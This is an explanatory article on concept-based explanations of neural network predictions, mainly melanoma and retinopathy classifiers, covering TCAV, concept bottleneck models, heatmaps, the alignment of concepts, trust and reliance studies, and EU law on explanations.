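# Explaining AI Predictions by Mapping Internal Representations to Domain Concepts

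## Concepts, internal representations and trust

A concept explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction in terms that people in the relevant field already use. For example, black dots at the edge of a mole and a bluish haze over its centre might explain why a model diagnosed melanoma. The network computes with long lists of unnamed numbers, so someone has to work out which of them, if any, correspond to these features. This work is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Many of the field's test cases are medical images, because doctors share a fairly settled vocabulary for what they see and remain responsible for the diagnosis whatever the software recommends.

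Attaching familiar reasons to a prediction is meant to give a doctor better grounds for accepting or rejecting it, but this works only if several separate conditions hold.

### One image through a network

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) shrank close-up photographs of moles to 224 by 224 pixels before feeding them to a network. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers. The network builds on a standard design called ResNet50, which has about fifty layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on the results, usually after setting negative ones to zero. Layers near the input respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later layers respond to larger patterns. The numbers a layer produces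 for an image are its activations, and they form the network's internal representation of the mole at that layer. The last of these representations in ResNet50 has 2,048 numbers.

In the plainest version of such a classifier, one more sum turns the list into a diagnosis. The network multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

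z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is 1.4, the probability of melanoma is about 80%. Training only adjusts the weights towards giving the right diagnosis on example images, and nobody chose what any of the 2,048 entries should stand for.

### What it means to find a concept

Dermatologists, by contrast, diagnose skin lesions by looking for features with agreed names. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) defines several of them. A pigment network is a grid of brown lines. An even grid usually points to a harmless mole (a nevus), while an uneven one can be a clue to melanoma. Streaks run outwards at the lesion's edge. A blue-whitish veil is a structureless blue patch under a whitish haze, and is a strong sign of melanoma. These features are domain concepts, properties that practitioners name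 and reason with. They are less clear-cut than their definitions suggest. When Chanda and colleagues had clinicians pick the features behind their diagnoses, the choices of two clinicians looking at the same image overlapped by only 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This disagreement carries over to any method that learns a concept from experts' labels.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) formally defines an interpretation as a function from a space E_m to a space E_h. The model's state is a point in E_m, whose axes are activations. People think in E_h, whose axes are concepts. The function need not be perfect or cover everything in either space.

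Researchers can look for a concept in a network using only example images. To look for the blue-whitish veil, they run images with and without a veil through the network and record the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and the direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept activation vector for "veil". If the classifier also sorts new images well above chance, the layer contains information about the veil. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the information is absent. Lucieri and colleagues found that every concept they tried beat a random baseline in a collection of 823 images, but many came out near the baseline in a collection of 200, which they attributed to the small number of positive examples.

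Finding a concept in this way does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a layer had just two activations, the network computed z = 3a₁ − 2, and a veil raised a₂ but left a₁ unchanged. A classifier could detect the veil perfectly from a₂, but the veil would not affect the diagnosis because z does not depend on a₂.

Kim and colleagues therefore also measured how much the score for a diagnosis changes when the activations move a tiny step in the concept's direction. This is the gradient of the score multiplied by the concept vector. In the toy network, the gradient is (3, 0) and the veil's vector is (0, 1), so the result is 0, as it should be. The result is harder to interpret in a real network. Veils occur mostly in melanomas, so the direction that separates veil images from the rest may partly be a direction for melanoma in general. Moving along it would then raise the melanoma score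 even if the network doesn't respond to veils themselves.

### Explaining afterwards or building the concepts in

Concept activation vectors are a post-hoc method, which researchers apply to a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts into the model's calculation. Chanda and colleagues' system predicts features from a dermatologists' list, such as "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules in the periphery", and diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two of the melanoma features. Concept bottleneck models also take this approach, computing their answer from predicted concepts alone.

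Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by construction. Rudin reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it would be the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. This objection applies most strongly to explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. A concept activation vector comes from the network's own activations and does not imitate the network. However, it leaves out most of what the network computes, and Rudin also objects to explanations that omit too much to make sense.

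Building concepts into a model has drawbacks. Chanda and colleagues needed 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images, and they acknowledge that steering a model towards human features may make it miss patterns that humans have not noticed. Kim and colleagues point out that anyone who already has a good working model may not want to replace it. Such reasons probably explain why, in a 2022 review that Chanda and colleagues cite, 27 of 29 studies of explainable AI on close-up skin images used post-hoc methods. Built-in concepts also explain only part of the calculation. The doctor knows that the diagnosis followed from "grey patterns", but still can't see how the model got from pixels to "grey patterns".

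### The gap that heatmaps leave

Most explanations in medical imaging are heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction but do not identify concepts. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes the simplest way to make one. The researcher covers a small patch of the image with grey, runs the network again, notes the change in the output, and repeats this for the other patches. If covering one patch lowers the probability of melanoma from 80% to 55%, that patch gets a strong colour. Faster methods trace influence backwards through the network in a single pass.

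Suppose the heatmap for the mole highlights the lower left. According to Chanda and colleagues, the doctor expects to find something medically relevant there, looks more closely, finds (say) an irregular streak, and concludes that the streak was the reason for the diagnosis. But the heatmap gave only a location, and the doctor inferred that the streak mattered. If a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark lies in the same area, the network may have reacted to that instead, since such marks can go along with the diagnosis in the training images. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and warn that it invites confirmation bias, in which people see the reason they would have given themselves.

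The same thing can happen in research. In *What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2018) made heatmaps for several kinds of lesion and had dermatologists interpret them. The dermatologists recognised blue-white veils and pigment networks in the coloured areas. They may well have been right about what the model used, but the heatmaps could not confirm it.

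Two examples from outside medicine show that heatmaps can mark the same location for different reasons. Rudin prints two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that guesses age from faces. The heatmaps marked the eye region for three people of very different ages, but the concept-level analysis pointed to large irises in the small child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the person over 60.

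People do poorly when they have to infer from a heatmap alone which concept a network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which of the two it depended on. Fifty people then studied heatmaps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. Their ratings correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as people who were right.

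Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test with two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. With one popular heatmap method, participants recognised the border's influence 53.7% of the time when the classifier used it and correctly ruled it out 49.7% of the time when the classifier did not. These participants also reported the highest confidence of any group. With concept explanations, the figures were 89.1% and 72.6%. However, participants knew in advance which flaw to look for, and a doctor in a clinic usually does not.

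### Trust, reliance and ten moles

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust as an attitude in which a person believes that a model will meet some expectation, which they call a contract, and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. Trust therefore cannot be measured where nothing is at stake. A model is trustworthy if it can fulfil the contract, and trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper proposes testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse without telling them, and measuring again. If trust does not change, something other than the model's trustworthiness caused it, such as an attractive interface.

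They also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. One is a track record, as with a doctor known for correct diagnoses. The other is reasoning that the user can follow and finds sound, which concept explanations are meant to provide. On their account, users most need a way to tell the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Even a model that is right only half the time becomes useful if an explanation shows which predictions are correct.

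Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance and distinguishes overreliance, which means accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Suppose the skin model assesses ten moles, gets seven right and three wrong, and three doctors use its answers. Each mole is either a melanoma or a nevus, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

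| | Follows the 7 right answers | Follows the 3 wrong answers | Doctor's correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 7 times | 3 times | 7 |
| Doctor B | 7 times | never | 10 |
| Doctor C | 5 times | once | 7 |

Doctor A follows the model every time and overrelies on it in three cases. If A would have followed a much worse model just as readily, A's trust is unwarranted even in the seven cases that turned out well. Doctor C makes the same number of mistakes as A but a different mix of them, so we can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone. We also can't identify the best doctor by the rate of agreement, because A agrees with the model most often but B performs best.

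Asking the doctors how much they trust the model would help only somewhat. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

Averages can mislead in the same way when explanations are added. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not become better at spotting errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

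Some critics would leave out explanations altogether. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that thorough testing can address worries about reliability without the problems that explanations bring. Chanda and colleagues agree that testing matters, but reply that a doctor has to judge the software's suggestions case by case. The example of the ten moles partly supports their reply, because testing would show Doctor A that the model is wrong three times in ten, but not which three predictions are wrong.

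### Four claims

The claim "this model can explain itself in dermatologists' terms" may therefore mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Claim | For the mole | Study that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable | The activations reveal whether there is a veil | Train a simple classifier on the activations and score it on new images |
| The model uses it | The veil changes the probability of melanoma | Change the veil, in the image or in the activations, and recompute |
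| A person understands the explanation | The doctor can state what part the veil played | Question people about a model whose workings the experimenter knows |
| The person relies on the model well | The doctor accepts right diagnoses and rejects wrong ones | Have people decide cases with the model's advice, and score right and wrong advice separately |

Tests of whether a model uses a concept can also show how much it relies on that concept. Achtibat and colleagues found that a network recognised photographs of safes partly by a watermark printed across them. For one such photograph, they switched off one by one the 20 channels that responded most to the watermark. The network's confidence changed, but it still classified the picture correctly, so it used the watermark without depending on it.

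The step from understanding to good reliance is the least certain. A named concept gives the doctor something to check, which a coloured patch does not. If the software reports a blue-whitish veil and the doctor sees none, the doctor could reasonably reject the diagnosis. But a hurried doctor may take the familiar phrase as a sign of competence and look less carefully. Only experiments that include wrong predictions can show which reaction is more common.

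Such experiments are scarce where they matter most. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, researchers judge most explanation methods by technical measures with no direct link to clinical usefulness, and have rarely tested prospectively whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors. Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

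## Theoretical arguments for explaining predictions through shared concepts

Few experiments have involved experts, so the case for concept explanations is largely theoretical. If the terms in a model's explanation mean what a doctor means by them, the doctor can check the reasons for a prediction much as they would check a colleague's. Each step of this argument depends on assumptions that could be false.

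### Checking a model's reasons

Suppose a concept bottleneck model scores each concept from 0 to 1, multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results. Its explanation is the list of scores and weights. For one mole, with invented numbers, the list might look like this:

| | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uneven pigment network | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
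| Constant | | | −1.6 |
| Total | | | 1.4 |

A total of 1.4 means an 80% probability of melanoma. The doctor looks at the mole, sees no veil and sets that score to 0, which lowers the total to −0.4 and the probability to 40%. This correction improves the prediction only if the model's "veil" score measures what the doctor means by "veil", and if the doctor is better than the model at judging whether a veil is present. The clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study agreed little about features, so some corrections of this kind will be mistakes.

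The doctor can also judge the step from concepts to diagnosis, and add information the model lacks. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but many may not know that it is missing. With a transparent model, they would see the omission. Similarly, a doctor who sees that the list above contains nothing about recent changes in the mole can ask the patient about them. This only works if the list is complete, because if the model also uses something that isn't on it, the doctor may count the same evidence twice.

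Sometimes the doctor will notice that a reason is bad. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, looked for the smallest sets of concepts that kept an image classifier's answer unchanged when they erased all the others. "Harbour" was enough for some correctly classified photographs of ships, and "forest" was enough for some of deer. Anyone can see that these are poor reasons, but only if they are on the list of concepts. If a model is restricted to dermatologists' terms, its explanation can't include a pen mark that it reacted to, which is one form of the objection that human vocabulary is too small. Spotting a bad reason also helps the user catch wrong answers only if that reason makes a wrong answer more likely. Most photographs of deer may well have trees in them, so a user who rejected every answer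 based on "forest" would throw out many correct ones.

### When a word means the same to both

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives an exact definition of a shared vocabulary. In the paper's thought experiment, a person turns knobs that each control one property of an image, such as the colour or shape of an object, while a display shows the model's variables. If a variable responds to only one knob, and does so in an orderly way, the person can give it that knob's name.

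Formally, let G₁, …, Gₙ be the properties and let M_j be one of the variables that the model shows to its user. The variables are aligned with the properties if each one can be written as

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) picks out the one property that belongs to variable j, N_j is independent random noise, and μ_j is a function. Every property that the person understands must have at least one variable. There are two further conditions:

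- As long as G_π(j) stays the same, M_j does not change, even if someone forcibly changes the other properties.
- As G_π(j) increases, the average value of M_j either always rises or always falls.

The condition about forced changes is equivalent to disentanglement, which researchers have often treated as a sign of interpretability. Alignment requires more than disentanglement. For example, a variable could depend only on a mole's diameter, but rise until the diameter reaches 6 millimetres and then fall. This variable is disentangled, but it can have the same value for a small mole and a large one, so calling it "diameter" would mislead the user.

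A variable can also predict a concept perfectly and still fail to be aligned with it. Let V be 1 if a mole has a veil and 0 if not, let P be 1 if there is a surgeon's pen mark in the picture, and suppose the model's "veil" variable is

M = 0.8V + 0.3P

M is 0 or 0.3 without a veil and 0.8 or 1.1 with one, so a cut-off at 0.5 always detects the veil correctly. But the pen mark changes M while V stays fixed, which breaks the condition about forced changes. If the model computes its melanoma score as z = 5M − 2, drawing a pen mark next to a harmless mole raises the probability of melanoma from 12% to 38%, and the explanation attributes the increase to a veil. This is concept leakage, and it is why Marconato and colleagues object to judging concepts by accuracy alone, the most common numerical test.

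The same definition applies when a particular person's concepts replace the properties of the image, and they argue that this is the version that matters. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that a patient couldn't understand with it. Labels from a public dataset may not match what either of them means by a word.

Real concepts are also harder to separate than knobs. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who turns the "temperature" knob expects the colour to change too, and would not call a variable "temperature" if it had no such effect. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, but they found no existing measure of alignment that suits these cases. For separable concepts, one can measure alignment by fitting a linear model that predicts the concepts from the variables and checking that each variable helps to predict only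 one concept. Medicine probably falls mostly into the harder case, because signs of disease often occur together for biological reasons.

Naming variables after training can fail in other ways. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses networks that learn to add handwritten digits without being told which digit is which. If a network has only swapped the labels of some digits, a person can fix this by renaming them, but renaming won't help if the network has learned to treat two different digits as the same one.

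*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that several translations between the model's concepts and a person's can fit equally well, including one in which each word has the opposite meaning. For example, a model could use a variable that is high when there is no veil and give it a negative weight. It would make the same diagnoses, so accuracy on the task can't settle which translation is right. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching a network's variables to n yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2^n labelled examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If the variables are already aligned, one change to each concept is enough, so about ten examples would do.

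They don't think communication needs perfect alignment, since people understand each other without agreeing exactly on what words mean. Alignment isn't enough either, because a confused or overloaded reader can misunderstand a well-aligned explanation. Alignment is also separate from faithfulness. Suppose someone trains a separate network to detect exactly what dermatologists call a "veil", and attaches its output to another network's diagnoses. The word is aligned, but the doctor learns nothing from it about how the other network reached its answer.

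### Concepts as directions

Many methods for finding concepts in a trained network assume that the concepts take a particular form. The linear representation hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues put it in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a method and does not test it.

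A concept activation vector is a direction, so it can only capture a concept that the network stores along a single direction. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, also treat each feature as a direction. Canizales and colleagues measure how strongly a concept is present by the cosine of the angle between the activations and the concept's direction, and erase the concept by setting that cosine to zero. If a network stores a concept in some other shape, these methods may miss part of it or erase the wrong thing.

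The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all features this way, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. Possible counterexamples to the strong version come from language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. A circle keeps December next to January, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such circles can arise when a network compresses features that are themselves linear, so they don't necessarily refute the hypothesis. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

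Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset at a time. Let a(x) be the layer's activations for input x, let y(x) be the correct value of the concept, and let ℓ measure the error of a prediction. The concept is linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b for which the average error is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε:

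E[ℓ(W·a(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

This claim is about whether a concept is readable. Lee and colleagues treat whether the model uses the concept as a separate claim that needs an intervention to test. Readability is also a weaker claim than alignment, because the "veil" variable that responded to pen marks would pass this test with no errors.

Some direct support comes from image networks. The survey cites work by Reizinger and colleagues, who tested whether linear classifiers could predict properties such as an object's size or position from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, the design on which Chanda and colleagues based their mole classifier. But results depend heavily on which concept one looks for. Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The classifiers distinguished black pieces from white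 ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers trained them to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The network had encoded the information in different terms from those people first looked for. Similarly, when a classifier fails to find a clinical concept, the network might still encode the relevant information in other terms.

Frequency in the training data may also matter. Merullo and colleagues found that language models tended to represent a relation linearly when the things it connects often appeared together in training, such as countries and their capitals, but not when they rarely did, such as companies and their chief executives. If image networks behave similarly, these methods would work worst for rare signs of disease, where a doctor might most want an explanation.

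Even where the hypothesis holds, a concept's direction may overlap with others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly stored and linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer with 2,048 activations can have at most 2,048 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Pushing the activations along one of these nearly perpendicular directions also moves them slightly along others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in practice, concept directions are rarely exactly perpendicular and can drift between layers.

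### Testing instead of explaining

Everyone in the debate over high-stakes decisions accepts that a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Rudin's most telling example is again COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated the program's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an imitation can reproduce the scores quite well by using race even if COMPAS never does. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. An explanation can also hide a dependence that does exist. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes a study in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, while its designers manipulated a popular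 explanation tool so that its output attributed the decisions to a harmless-looking attribute such as age.

Rudin denies that replacing black boxes with interpretable models usually reduces accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and from finding and correcting errors in the data. This is good evidence for Rudin's view when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. For images, Rudin claims only that "some forms of interpretability" need not reduce accuracy. Others have argued that insisting on interpretability in medicine does reduce accuracy, and have called this insistence a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend it against that charge.

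Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, respond to the failures of explanations by recommending thorough validation instead, both internal (on held-back data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere). They also warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use. Their advice assumes that suitable explanation methods are not available, so a method that passed the right tests would not contradict it. *To explain or not to explain?* gives further arguments on the same side: that clinicians care more about whether a source of information is reliable than about how it works, that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and that a doctor may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

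Chanda and colleagues give the usual reply, that validation doesn't establish whether an individual prediction is reliable. Suppose an external test on 1,000 photographs of moles finds that a model is right 90% of the time. It is right on 95% of the 800 clean photographs but only 70% of the 200 that contain pen marks. A doctor who relies on the 90% figure for a marked photograph will trust the model too much. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends that physicians be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it, although it finds every current approach somewhat unsatisfactory. Yoon and colleagues (2021) want interpretability to have primacy "alongside empiricism", which would mean relying on both explanation and testing.

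This reply is correct, but it shows only that the doctor needs information about the individual case, which need not be a concept explanation. The testers could have reported results for marked photographs separately, if they had thought of it. A model could also attach a well-calibrated probability to each answer, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are right. Jacovi and colleagues mention that calibrated probabilities can serve the same purpose as an explanation that shows users where a model tends to be right. But a doctor can't learn from a probability what to check. A doctor who learns that the model reacted to a pen mark can wipe it off and take another photograph.

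Jacovi and colleagues' account of warranted trust explains much of this disagreement. Ghassemi and colleagues are in effect asking for extrinsic trust, which is based on a track record. It is warranted only if the evaluation is itself trustworthy, which requires above all that the test cases resemble future ones. Rudin wants models that can earn intrinsic trust, which is based on their reasoning. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition even if its words are familiar. A patient who doesn't know what a veil indicates can't meet the second, even if the explanation is perfect. On this account, concept explanations can give intrinsic trust mainly to people who already know the field.

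Familiar words can produce trust without meeting either condition. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool but not significantly more accurate.

### What European law asks for

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but it does not require one in terms of concepts. Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, such a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that were actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation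 to be faithful to the model as well as plausible. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is narrower than the general call for understandable reasons that Sengupta and colleagues attribute to the Act. It entitles people to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the decision significantly affects them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 would probably not help a patient with a suspicious mole, because diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under the Act's provisions on regulated products such as medical devices, which the article does not cover.

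## Measurements of named concepts in trained networks

Explaining what a network did requires measurements inside it. These are easiest to make when researchers already have a name for a concept and images that show it, because they can then search the activations for something that responds to it. Researchers first examined one unit at a time, and now mostly examine directions that combine many units.

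### Single units

An image network applies each unit at many positions across a picture, so the unit produces a coarse map of where it responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with a large collection of pictures in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit *k*, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture and marked the area M_k where it was above that level. They then compared M_k with the area L_c that carries the label *c*, adding up over all pictures:

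IoU(k, c) = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|

If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and the two areas share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels, but other cut-offs changed only the number of detectors, not which networks had more of them. Among units in the top layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because the collection had too few words for the simple patterns there.

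Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They took a layer of 256 units from a network that recognises places and rotated its axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. With two units, a rotation by 45 degrees would turn (a₁, a₂) into ((a₁ + a₂)/√2, (a₂ − a₁)/√2). The rotation loses no information, and the network gives exactly the same answers if the next layer first undoes it. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

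The concepts lined up with the network's own units much better than with arbitrary directions, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. A network can perform equally well without such units, though, so good accuracy doesn't indicate that we will find them. The rotation preserved whatever the original units represented, but along directions that no longer matched single units. A search through single units would miss a concept that a network stored this way from the start. It would also miss any concept without a label in the collection, and few clinical signs have pixel-by-pixel labels.

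### Testing with concept activation vectors

The method of Kim and colleagues, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), needs only examples of the concept and can find it along any direction. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher would do the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
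2. Train a linear classifier on the activations of both sets at one layer to get the concept activation vector *v*, and scale it to length 1.
3. For each picture *x* of a zebra, with activations *f(x)*, multiply the gradient of the zebra score *h* by *v* to get the picture's sensitivity to stripes: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
4. Count the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

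Take a layer with two activations, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra pictures:

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score would be the same whether picture 4's sensitivity were 0.0002 or 200. A concept with a score of 0.9 therefore pushes the answer in the same direction more consistently than one with 0.75, but it isn't necessarily more important. Canizales and colleagues add that we can't tell from sensitivity whether the network needed the concept to reach its answer, or whether the concept would have been enough.

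Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, and that vector may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a direction that raises the class score as often as it lowers it. They discard concepts that fail. In one layer, this removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras. The test doesn't rule out vectors that are correlated with another concept. For example, a "veil" vector that is partly a melanoma vector can give high scores in all 500 runs. Separately, the vectors vary with the choice of example pictures.

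The vector also reflects whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the three most similar showed pinstripes, presumably because chief executives often wear suits.

The choice of layer can also make a TCAV score misleading. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, point out that in ResNet-50 only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last layers. The gradient there is the same for every picture, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the TCAV score has to be 0 or 1. When they ran TCAV with the default settings of the software library Captum, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Such a score of 1 reflects a single angle between two vectors, though a reader might take it for overwhelming evidence.

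Kim and colleagues used the captioned pictures described earlier to check whether TCAV gives the right answer when that answer is known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both the networks' reliance on the picture and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable.

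TCAV did less well on features of moles, which are harder to tell apart than a caption and a cucumber. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect one dermatological feature each, using pairs of images that differed strongly in that feature and little in six others. TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 16. It failed for all four classifiers with a vision transformer design, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Another method, which generates images and increases one feature at a time, identified the right feature for all 16. Both results depend on feature labels that came from another model, not from dermatologists, and the researchers limit their conclusions about TCAV to the implementations and layers they tried. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), TCAV "remains largely research-focused" in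 that field.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that uses photographs of the back of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, a treatable retinal disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

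For grade 4, the TCAV scores matched medical knowledge: they were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign that doctors don't use to diagnose it. For grade 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysms more common at grade 2. In a related mistake, the network often graded mild cases as 2 when they were 1. After seeing this, the doctor the researchers consulted wanted to make the model give HMA less importance for grade 1.

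Concept explanations are meant to work this way. An expert compared the model's reasons with medical knowledge and found a mismatch that pointed towards a real weakness. The link between the mismatch and the weakness is uncertain, though. The high score means that moving towards HMA raises the network's output for grade 1. This would explain why the network chose grade 2 instead only if HMA raises the output for grade 2 by more. That is plausible, but Kim and colleagues inferred the connection from the pattern and did not reduce the influence of HMA to see whether the errors went away. They also used only one model and one doctor. And since a TCAV score describes a whole class of images, a doctor can't use it to identify which patients the network has graded wrongly.

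### Tracing a single prediction

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and hands it back through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a_i is an input, w_ij its weight in unit *j*, z_ij = a_i w_ij its contribution, and z_j the sum of all contributions to that unit, then input *i* receives

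R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

For example, if two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 1.5, they receive 1.0 and 0.5 of that relevance. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* explains that the rules conserve relevance, so the shares of all the pixels add up to the output score. These shares form an ordinary heatmap. Concept relevance propagation keeps only the relevance that passes through one chosen channel (the units that apply the same pattern across the image), so it can produce a separate heatmap for each channel.

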